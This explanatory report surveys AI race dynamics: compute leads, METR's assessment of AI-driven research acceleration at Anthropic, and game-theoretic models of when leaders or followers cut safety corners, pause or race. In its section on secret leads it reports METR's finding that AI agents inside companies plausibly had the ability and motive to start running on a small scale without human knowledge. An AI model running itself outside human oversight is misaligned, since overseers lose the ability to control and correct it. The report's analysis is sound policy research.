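Diminishing returns also limit the leader. AI Futures Project modelled a developer with 1,000 times as many researchers, all as good as the best humans, but no more chips. Progress sped up only 25-fold, because the researchers had to wait for compute to test their ideas. That is still an enormous acceleration, but the same limit means a follower can't easily make up for a shortage of chips with more researchers, which helps preserve an American lead in compute.

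### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks to study internal data and interview staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to three times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it.

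The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, which includes models the company hasn't released. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores rose only 1.4 times as fast when METR included models from all developers. METR considered two explanations for the difference: Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or other companies tune their models to benchmarks more. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may also exaggerate progress on tasks that are harder to check.

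Employees gave a much higher estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In July, METR (2026) had already used an eightfold increase in the code that Anthropic's researchers produced to show how a large gain in one task can become a much smaller gain overall. In one standard economic model, if researchers used to spend half their time coding, that increase raises their total output by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If compute is the bottleneck, the company speeds up by less than that.

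Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much". Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, said the details were commercially sensitive. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish also said publishing them risked showing others how to go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. If he is right, at least some of the methods behind the acceleration hadn't yet spread to competitors.

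METR's report changed some forecasts sharply. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timeline in their group, had given only a 50 percent chance of such AI arriving before 2029. Most of the group's simple extrapolations now give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

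These forecasts can change a lot in a few months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's date for AI that can replace software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The blogger thezvi takes METR's evidence seriously but doesn't agree with the new date, and in *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

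An early date would favour the United States, since China can't make many more chips by 2027. But Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for such a model, and perhaps the model itself. METR studied only one company. Chinese developers can also use their own models for research, as well as American ones when they can get access, so a speed-up at Anthropic doesn't by itself show that the gap between the countries will grow.

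### How did earlier forecasts turn out?

In his January 2025 essay, Amodei judged that DeepSeek's V3 was close to American models that were seven to ten months older. He guessed that the major American companies had at most two or three times as many chips as DeepSeek, and expected that gap to grow greatly because of export controls. It probably did, since even the lowest estimate for 2026 is 3.5 to 1.

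The lag in models didn't grow to match, and in July 2026 Kimi K3 came out only 4.4 months behind. Amodei had also thought that smuggling a million chips would be difficult. Epoch's central estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, so he was right, but China got further than his essay implied.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published the same month, suggested that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to be more efficient. Chinese developers did become more efficient, but they kept complaining about a lack of chips. China's fairly steady lag doesn't settle whether the controls sped up or slowed its progress, because nobody knows how fast it would have advanced without them.

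In an older forecast, CNAS was too pessimistic about followers, expecting developers without access to better chips to be "quickly priced out" of frontier research. But CNAS also estimated that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. That helps explain how Chinese companies could stay within months of the frontier with far fewer chips.

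AI Futures Project made the closest forecast of the lag between models. *Why America Wins*, a companion to its 2025 scenario AI 2027, forecast a lag of three to six months, and most measurements in 2026 fell between four and eight. This forecast did better than CNAS's partly because AI Futures Project expected the leader's ideas to keep leaking. Its forecast of compute shares was also within a few percentage points of RAND's estimate for 2025. But it expected China to start merging its compute into a single national project in 2026, and late that year the leading Chinese developers were still separate, competing companies.

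## In theory, does a bigger lead make a developer more careful?

Researchers have built several mathematical models of AI races to work out when competitors cut corners on safety. In the models that include a lead, a bigger one usually makes the leader more careful, because the leader can take more precautions and still finish first. The follower may be more reckless, though. Whether a lead makes the race as a whole safer depends on how much luck decides the winner and on whether the loser's AI can also cause a disaster.

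### A race without luck

Much of the later work builds on a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone.

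A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team builds a safe AI first, the losing team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team dislikes losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the runner-up to overtake. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so its expected payoff is about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking isn't worth it as long as

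s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ / e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if its lead, Δ, is at least e. This is the result in the paper, which gives the reasoning in words.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75 percent. The runner-up expects a payoff of 0.05 whether it overtakes the leader or concedes. Halving enmity to 0.4 raises the leader's safety level to 0.5, and so does doubling the lead to 0.4. In this model, better relations with a rival can therefore improve safety as much as a longer lead does.

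Lead and safety are measured in the same units, so a lead of 1 equals the advantage a developer would gain by dropping every precaution. If full precautions delay a developer by ten months, a lead of 0.2 is two months. The company described earlier is one month ahead of its closest American rival and seven months ahead of the best Chinese developer. If its enmity towards both is 0.8, its lead over the Chinese developer would allow a safety level of 0.7 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 0.88. But the American rival limits it to 0.1 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 0.13, so a longer lead over the Chinese developer wouldn't make the company any more careful.

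### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when teams' capabilities are random, between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is small, teams differ little in capability, so a team can easily win by cutting safety. Capability matters much more when μ is large. The table applies their formulas with enmity set to 0.8.

| What each team knows | μ = 0.6, two teams | μ = 0.6, five teams | μ = 3, two teams | μ = 3, five teams |
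|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 63% | 85% | 0% | 25% |
| Only its own capability | 78% | 88% | 12% | 40% |
| Everyone's capability | 75% | 88% | 24% | 47% |

In every row of the table, five teams are more dangerous than two. When everyone's capability is known, this is because the top two teams are usually closer together if more teams compete. With μ = 0.6, the average lead is 0.2 with two teams and 0.1 with five. Extra teams can make the race safer if capability matters even more than in the table and each team knows only its own capability. With more teams, the winner is more likely to be very capable, and very capable teams feel safe enough to be careful.

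The race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race. Once teams know their own capability, telling them their rivals' can raise or lower the risk. For two teams, it lowers the risk slightly when μ = 0.6 but doubles it when μ = 3. Teams that know everyone's capability cut corners whenever the top two are close. If they know only their own, the winner cuts corners only if it is weak, which means all the others must be weak too.

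### When the leader pauses and the follower races

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries trying to build superintelligence. Four variables determine what each country does.

| Variable | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Capability gap (Δ) | How far the leader is ahead |
| Winner's advantage (W) | How much better winning is than letting the other country win safely, from 0 to 1 |
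| Cost of lost control (C) | How bad a catastrophe would be, if winning safely is worth 1 |
| Uncertainty (σ) | How much luck affects who wins |

The winner's advantage plays the same role as enmity in the older model. The main change is in how much harm losing control can do. In the older model, a disaster is never worse than a rival's victory at maximum enmity, but here it can be many times worse. The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but one of the countries always wins in its formulas, so σ instead measures how much luck affects which one wins.

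Each country either pauses or races. "Pausing" here is closer to taking every precaution, since a country that pauses can still win. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. The 15 percent is a judgement based on surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more.

If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

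P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

If only one country races, it gains 0.15 on the other. Each country picks the option with the higher expected payoff, which leads to one of four outcomes: both pause, both race, both would pause if each trusted the other to do the same, or the leader pauses while the follower races. The next table uses the thresholds in the paper's appendix for a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) in which luck matters little (σ = 0.1).

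| Cost of lost control | Countries level | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 3 | Both pause if they trust each other | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 5 | Both pause if they trust each other | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

At a cost of 3, the lead makes the leader careful and the follower reckless. If both countries paused, the follower would have only a 12 percent chance of winning, and losing a winner-takes-all race is worth nothing to it. If it races while the leader pauses, its chance rises to 38 percent. The follower therefore races, because its expected payoff from racing is 0.38 × (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 3) ≈ 0.15, compared with 0.12 from pausing.

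The leader knows this and still pauses, because its expected payoff is 0.45 if it pauses and 0.30 if it races too. When it pauses, it still wins 62 percent of the time. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that the United States can't pause because China won't. At this point in the model, that argument is wrong, though it is right at a cost of 1, where the leader does better by racing.

When the harm from a catastrophe is set at 5, the same lead removes the need for trust. The leader will pause whatever the follower does, so the follower has no reason to fear that the leader will race, and a catastrophe is now bad enough to deter the follower from racing too. A lead can therefore remove the need for trust or prevent a joint pause, depending on how much the follower fears a catastrophe.

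A lead lowers the risk of catastrophe even if the follower is reckless. If both countries race, the risk is 15 percent. If only the follower races, it is about 6 percent, because the follower wins only 38 percent of the time and the careful leader wins otherwise. With a lead of 0.4, the follower would win only 8 percent of the time, and the risk would be about 1 percent. At a cost of 3, the follower races however long the lead is, so a longer lead makes the case where only the follower races safer only by making the follower less likely to win.

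The follower is less careful than the leader in the older model too. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that the follower's safety level is 1 − e times the leader's, where e is enmity, or 0.05 in the first example. At maximum enmity the follower takes no precautions, however far behind it is. This does no harm in the older model because the follower never wins, but if luck affects the race, the follower sometimes wins.

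Hostility seems to matter most to how followers behave. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, finds that when the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower isn't very capable, the follower doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe related work in which a larger gap lowers the risk when rivals are mildly hostile but raises it when they are very hostile. They also point out that most countries far behind in nuclear weapons don't try to build them, and that North Korea, which is unusually hostile to its rivals, is an exception. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds some experimental evidence.

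A leader could also offer the follower something in exchange for not racing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the follower gives up one risky technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If the rewards of winning are high, the deal works only when the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

Roussel and colleagues think fear of losing control of AI is growing, so they are optimistic that both countries could come to prefer a pause. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls, international summits and new government safety institutes. This evidence shows that concern has grown, but it doesn't show that the concern outweighs the fear of losing to a rival, which is the comparison that matters in their model. Two of the authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

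### Luck and secrecy

Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the older model by adding luck, which they measure by how decisive a race is. In a decisive race, a small advantage almost guarantees victory. In a less decisive race, a team that cuts corners may gain little, so both sides tend to be careful even if neither is ahead. Decisiveness equals 1/σ, so the examples above, with σ = 0.1, have a fairly high decisiveness of 10.

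They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. This suggests caution becomes harder as a technology gets closer to working. In the early years of nuclear research, when estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, American, German and Soviet physicists still published important results. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb. It later went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear reaction could ignite the atmosphere.

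Luck also affects whether sharing information makes a race safer. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety sharply. In one example with high enmity, sharing makes the race safer when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. At a decisiveness of 6, a team whose score is 0.2 higher wins about 77 percent of the time. The older paper's warning about too much information therefore applies only to some races.

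A lead can make a developer careful only if the developer knows about it. When capabilities are secret, a team has to judge its position from its own capability, and it may be badly wrong. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States built missiles quickly because it thought it was behind. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had four. AI companies could likewise overestimate their rivals' unreleased models.

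These historical cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because the researchers chose cases that fit it. The researchers also leave out other explanations. For example, a country might stay out of a nuclear race because it fears sanctions or an attack, not because it knows it is too far behind to win.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens if the loser's AI can cause a disaster too. The risk rises because the loser is usually the less careful side, and because each side benefits less from its own precautions when part of the danger comes from the other. This weakens the case for relying on a lead. Finishing a year after the leader doesn't make a reckless follower's superintelligence any safer. In this case, the lead helps only if the leader uses the extra time to make the follower's AI less dangerous, for example by sharing safety methods or building defences.

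The leader may also be less careful if the follower cares less about disasters. The paper suggests that autocracies may care less, and finds that a democracy would then take fewer precautions when competing with an autocracy than when competing with another democracy.

### What if more firms join the race?

In theory, a developer's caution depends on the number of competitors as well as the distance between them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms leads them to put a larger share into speed. Artificial general intelligence then comes sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

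If the industry has more than a certain number of firms, they race even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. A firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by another, so it may as well try to win. UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the researchers work, suggests this could explain why AI executives warn about the dangers of AI while spending billions to develop it.

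Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development. It can also make AI safer when there are few firms, because some of the extra resources go to safety, but it makes AI less safe when there are many. So more chips for American developers could improve safety or make it worse, depending on how many companies are racing. A national lead doesn't by itself reduce that number.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where each new company brings its own compute.

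| Companies racing | Share of compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 81% |

The direction of Gan's result is more trustworthy than the numbers. Gan took the 75 percent figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and adjusted the model so that three companies would spend half their compute on capability research. The companies also start at the same level, so the model can't show the effect of a lead.

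### Do the results depend on the assumptions?

All these models simplify heavily, most importantly by assuming that the race has one very valuable prize. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage over the losers. If they are right, developers have less reason to cut corners. In the two-country model, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the harm from losing control at which evenly matched rivals both pause, even if they don't trust each other, from 8.9 to 5.9. In Gan's model, halving how strongly speed affects who wins cuts the share of compute that three companies devote to capability research from 50 percent to 8 percent, and the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 49 percent.

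When the prize is smaller, a lead still allows more caution, but the leader needs a smaller lead to be equally careful. By the first formula, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.25 when enmity is 0.8, and full safety when enmity is 0.2.

Gan also shows that developers might be careful without any lead. If every company immediately published everything it learned about improving capabilities, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose together. In an ordinary close race, by contrast, companies are level but any of them could still pull ahead. Full and immediate publication is an ideal case, since real companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals could use what they publish.

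In most of the models, each side also chooses once and sticks to its choice. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) points this out about two of them, and its own model lets firms change speed over time. With a single choice, a leader can't take precautions for a few months, watch its lead shrink and then speed up again. Single-choice models still capture the basic trade-off, which is that precautions use up some of the lead, but they are a poor guide to how long a leader can keep taking precautions.

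UChicago Harris and Gan also disagree about whether rivals slow down when one company does. According to UChicago Harris, they do if the company credibly commits to slowing down. Gan finds that it depends on the prize, and that small reductions by one company can even make its rivals speed up. When one of three companies almost stops capability research, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their compute. This reduces risk by about a quarter as much as if all three followed the same limit.

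In most of these models, safety only slows developers down. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the original paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objects that developers need some kinds of safety to make AI work well in the real world. For example, a company whose software agents delete customers' files will lose business. If precautions slow a team down only half as much as the original model assumes, the same algebra gives a safety level of 2Δ/e, so the leader in the first example would choose 0.5 instead of 0.25. Halving the slowdown therefore increases safety as much as doubling the lead, and if precautions didn't slow development at all, a developer wouldn't need a lead to be careful.

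Competitors may lose part of this benefit by going faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the companies kept to the same speed. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent.

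## What if rivals can watch each other and change speed?

Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that can watch each other's progress and change speed whenever they like. They find that companies interested only in profit can keep to a safe pace without a government forcing them, as long as a disaster is likely enough and neither company can hide its progress for too long.

### A race against a moving safety line

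Each company picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is its total progress so far. The safety line is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a steady speed, g, between 0 and 1. Risk depends only on the more capable company, and there is none while that company is on or below the line. Once it crosses the line, a disaster can happen at any time, and going further never makes one less likely. Pausing beyond the line doesn't end the risk until safety catches up.

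A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Until then, a company with capability A whose rival has capability B earns

profit = e^(αA − βB)

Here α is how much a company gains from its own progress, and β is how much it loses from its rival's progress. Because α is larger than β, both companies earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate r, which has to be higher than α − β.

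The examples below use invented values: α = 0.5, β = 0.3, g = 0.5 and r = 0.3, with time in years. If one company races for a year while the other pauses, the racing company's profit grows by 65 percent and its rival's falls by 26 percent. If both race for a year, each company's profit grows by 22 percent.

### What the leader does with its lead

In Fudenberg and Koh's "pacing strategy," a company that is behind races until it catches up. The leader advances to the safety line or a chosen distance beyond it, then pauses until either the line or its rival catches up. If the line catches up first, the leader moves with it while the rival closes the remaining gap. Once both companies are level and on the line, they stay on it.

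Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead of its rival and 0.1 beyond the line. It pauses, and safety catches up after 0.2 years. By then the rival has narrowed the gap to 0.1. The leader now advances at half speed, so the rival needs another 0.2 years to draw level. The leader has paused or slowed down for a total of 0.4 years without being overtaken.

A leader loses little by slowing down while it is ahead, because the rival adds no danger until it overtakes and the leader still earns more than the rival. In one of the paper's examples, a leader slows down until a rival that never slows has caught up, then races again. This gives it only 1.5 percent less value than racing throughout.

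But the leader gives up its whole lead by waiting, and a longer lead is worth more to it. Suppose the risk beyond the line is a constant 0.15 a year, or about a 14 percent chance of disaster in a year. With the values above, a leader on the line will wait if it is less than about 0.9 years ahead, and race if it is further ahead. While its rival catches up, the leader is safe but its profit slowly shrinks, which at this level of risk is worse than racing. It accepts this only because safe, shared growth follows, and the longer its lead, the longer it must wait for that growth. So a bigger lead can make a developer less willing to slow down, which is the opposite of the usual result when each side chooses only once.

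Companies can also wait too long to slow down. If they are level with each other and more than half a year's full-speed progress past the line, they prefer to race, because safety would need over a year to catch up.

### How much danger does pacing need?

The risk may rise as the leader moves further beyond the line, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant yearly risk that would make racing from the safety line worth the same to a company as it is under the actual, changing risk. Two cutoffs determine what happens:

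lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

upper cutoff = (1 − g)α = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

| Effective hazard | What companies do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | They race, and joint pacing can't last |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | Either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 0.25 | Pacing can last, and racing in all circumstances can't |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that both companies get if they race instead of pacing. When the risk is below this cutoff, racing is worth it to them even if they could trust each other completely. Threats don't make them pace either, because a company that races is guaranteed at least what it would earn if both raced.

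The upper cutoff is the growth that a leader gives up by slowing to the speed of safety. If the hazard is higher than that, the leader does better by slowing down for as long as it is ahead, even if its rival never slows down. This is the clearest case in the model of a lead making a developer more cautious.

In the middle range, both companies would earn more by pacing, but each races if it expects the other to race regardless. It can therefore be self-fulfilling to argue that one side can't slow down because the other won't.

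Faster progress on safety lowers both cutoffs, because companies that keep to the safety line give up less speed. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 0.05 and 0.125. The companies count only their own lost profits. If they also counted the harm to everyone else, they would pace at lower levels of risk.

### A secret lead is different from a visible one

In the setup so far, each company sees its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that develop models internally and deploy them after a fixed delay. A rival sees a model only when the company deploys it, which is also when the model starts to earn money and create risk. Both companies pace until one sees that the other has stopped pacing, and then they race.

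Cheating becomes more attractive the longer it takes to detect. A company that secretly races for a year gains half a year on a rival that is still pacing at half speed. The rival can race once it finds out, but it can't recover the lost ground. With the same values and a constant hazard, the longest detection delay at which companies would still keep pacing is as follows.

| Hazard beyond the safety line | Longest delay |
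|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Pacing fails at any delay |
| 0.15 | 1.8 years |
| 0.20 | 4.6 years |
| 0.24 | 11.5 years |
| 0.25 or more | Any delay |

Both cutoffs from the first version of the model therefore reappear. At 0.25 or more, pacing is a stable outcome however long the delay, but it isn't guaranteed, because both companies racing is also stable.

These delays are much longer than the three months between the end of Mythos's training and its limited release. In the example, three months of secrecy would break an arrangement to pace only if the hazard were barely above 0.1. But the mathematical model caps everyone's speed at 1, and a company that used its hidden AI model to speed up its own research could gain much more in the same three months.

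If a lead is visible, the follower can see the leader slow down and has a reason to expect that both will pace themselves together once it catches up. If the lead is secret, the follower has no such reason, because it can't tell whether the leader has paused or is still racing.

The model also treats hidden systems as harmless until deployment, but they can be dangerous earlier. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on a small scale without human knowledge. If hidden systems are dangerous before deployment, cheating is less attractive, but secret racing is more dangerous for everyone.

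Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from letting an outside evaluator such as METR track their internal progress. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already given METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about their pace of progress, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). No Chinese developer took part. Such access would shorten the delay only if it continued and METR could tell the other companies when one of them sped up.

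### When seeing more makes things worse

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said he thought so. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), studies what happens when each company is unsure whether the other would stop.

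In this version, a company that stops cannot restart, and its rival finds out only after a random delay. If these delays tend to be long enough, both companies may race until a disaster happens, even if each knows that the other is rational. Neither wants to stop first, because its rival would keep advancing for too long before responding.

Suppose each company also thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. In one example, the average delay in detecting a stop has these effects:

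| Average delay (in the model's units of time) | Can willing companies stop? |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 | Yes, if both stop at the same agreed moment |
| Between 0.6 and 2.3 | No, they race until disaster |
| Less than 0.6 | Yes, one can stop first and expect a willing rival to follow |

Faster detection does harm in the middle range because each company loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Both would rather wait, so neither stops. Such a low level of trust is enough in the other two cases only because disaster is very likely in this example. A little more transparency may therefore not help rivals who deeply distrust each other.

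### Governments have less time to respond as a pause goes on

Countries face a similar problem if they agree to pause together. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that is six months behind and secretly restarts development while the leader stays paused. At the beginning of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, which is longer than its six-month lag because it has less to copy as it gets closer.

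However, both countries keep adding chips during the pause. A follower that started cheating after one year would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that started after two years would catch up in 5.7 months. Inspectors who take ten months to discover cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

Under Gan's assumptions, the countries have reason to keep to the agreement for almost 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, this would rise to almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, they would never agree. At the start, a 32 percent chance that monitoring catches the follower in time is enough to deter cheating, although a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

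The deadline matters only if a temporary lead is decisive. In Gan's main example, even if the follower cheats throughout a three-year pause, the original leader regains the lead and reaches the final milestone first. Capping compute growth during the pause should also give governments more time, because that growth shortens the window.

### How much does the prize contribute to racing?

Knowing why companies race would help in choosing a remedy. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three competing companies and calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the hazard of development before a company will accept it. For a racing company, the required reduction is about 8.3 percent a month, which has three parts.

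| Reason to go faster | Contribution (percent a month) |
|---|---|
| Companies prefer to receive profits sooner | 0.25 |
| Each ignores the risk it imposes on the other two | 0.50 |
| Arriving earlier improves the odds of winning the prize | 7.5 |

If a rule set the same speed for every company, only the first part would remain, so the companies would accept far more delay. In the model, a company that arrives a year before a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning.

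The prize looks less dominant when Gan compares the chances of catastrophe, which are 75 percent with racing and 6 percent under a common rule. Removing competition for the prize first lowers the chance to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the total improvement. If companies first have to count all the risk their own research creates, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the prize then contributes only 39 percent of the total improvement. The prize's share averages 65 percent across the two orders, or 44 percent if racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent.

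The prize's large share is partly a result of the method. Gan sets how strongly the prize depends on speed so that the model produces the assumed race. The prize's share therefore includes whatever the other two causes can't explain, even the effect of any motives the model leaves out, such as fear of a careless rival.

Gan concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, won't slow the race because it leaves companies free to choose their speed. But it could lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent if it led every company to raise safety's share of compute from 5 to 25 percent, even with all the remaining compute going to capability research. Adding a common rule on speed would lower the chance to 4 percent.

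In Gan's model, each company chooses one level of research and keeps to it, so it can't slow down on condition that its rivals do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, audits could help by showing each company that its rivals aren't secretly racing, a benefit that Gan's model leaves out. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish the audit results.

### When waiting offers no protection

Tan (2026) is much more pessimistic in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. The paper models two equally capable rivals that are already racing. Each must decide whether to deploy a very powerful AI before the other does, and a disaster would hurt both equally, whoever caused it.

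Suppose deploying costs 1, the AI has a 50 percent chance of being safe, and a disaster costs each side 10. If the winner gets the whole prize, V, the expected payoffs are

deploying first = 0.5V − 5 − 1

letting the rival deploy = −5

The expected loss of 5 from a disaster appears in both lines, so it has no effect on the choice. Deploying first is better whenever the prize is worth more than 2, but it has a positive expected value only above 12. Between 2 and 12, both sides rush to deploy something they expect to make them worse off. Tan calls this the "suicide region". If a disaster caused a loss of 20 instead, the upper limit would rise to 22 but the lower one would stay at 2, so the worse disaster would not deter either side.

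In nuclear deterrence, a country that holds back can expect to survive if its rival also holds back. Tan instead assumes that the rival will deploy an equally unsafe system anyway, so holding back protects no one. Tan's two payoffs leave out the case where neither side deploys.

A developer is even more eager to deploy if it believes its own AI is safer than its rival's. If it thinks its AI has a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has 50 percent, deploying first lowers the expected damage by 0.1 × 10 = 1. That fully offsets the developer's loss from deploying, so it deploys however small the prize.

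Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh largely about whether any developer has a lead. In their model, the leader gains some safety by waiting because its rival can't cause a disaster until it overtakes the leader. In Tan's, the rivals are level, so a developer gains nothing by waiting. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could change this. If monitoring showed the leader that the follower was far from being able to deploy, the leader could stop worrying about being beaten and weigh the risks properly. But if it showed the follower that the leader was about to deploy, the follower might rush out an unsafe system first. Tan therefore wants verification combined with an agreement to share the prize. If the two sides shared it equally, neither would have a reason to deploy first.

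### The numbers nobody has

The most important unknown in all these models is how dangerous racing is. The table applies the cutoffs from the Fudenberg and Koh example to three estimates of the chance of catastrophe during an 18-month race, each converted into a constant yearly hazard. Gan uses the two higher estimates. The lowest, 10 percent, is at the top of the range of median answers in surveys of AI researchers, although those surveys didn't ask about an 18-month race.

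| Chance of catastrophe in 18 months | Yearly hazard | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | 0.92 | Pacing survives any delay in detection |
| 25 percent | 0.19 | Pacing or racing, depending on expectations |
| 10 percent | 0.07 | Racing only |

Plausible estimates therefore lead to all three outcomes. The cutoffs are also uncertain, because doubling both α and β would double them, and nobody has measured how much a company's profit depends on its own progress and its rival's. Nobody knows where the safety line is or how fast it is moving, so a leader can't tell whether it has already crossed the line.

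Tan says that in practice we can't observe how bad a disaster would be or how likely an AI is to be safe. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control for countries. The delay before rivals learn about a hidden model is easier to estimate, because companies sometimes reveal later when they finished training it.

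## How do people and AI models behave in simulated races?

In the mathematical models, developers work out their best move and play it. Researchers have given similar choices to AI models and to people, who played short simulated races for small sums of money. In the main experiment, players responded more clearly to their rival's last move than to whether they were ahead or behind.

### A race with two speeds

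Han, Pereira and colleagues designed the game behind these experiments in *To regulate or not* (2019). Players race over many rounds to build a very powerful AI, and in each round a player develops safely or unsafely. Safe development costs money and moves the player forward at speed 1. Unsafe development is free and moves the player forward at a higher speed, s, but a player who is always unsafe has a probability p of a setback that wipes out their earnings.

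Suppose the final prize is worth far more than anything players earn along the way. Two safe players share the prize. Two unsafe players also share it but finish s times as fast, so each earns s times as much per round if it avoids a setback. Both are therefore better off being safe if (1 − p)s is less than 1, which means

p > 1 − 1/s

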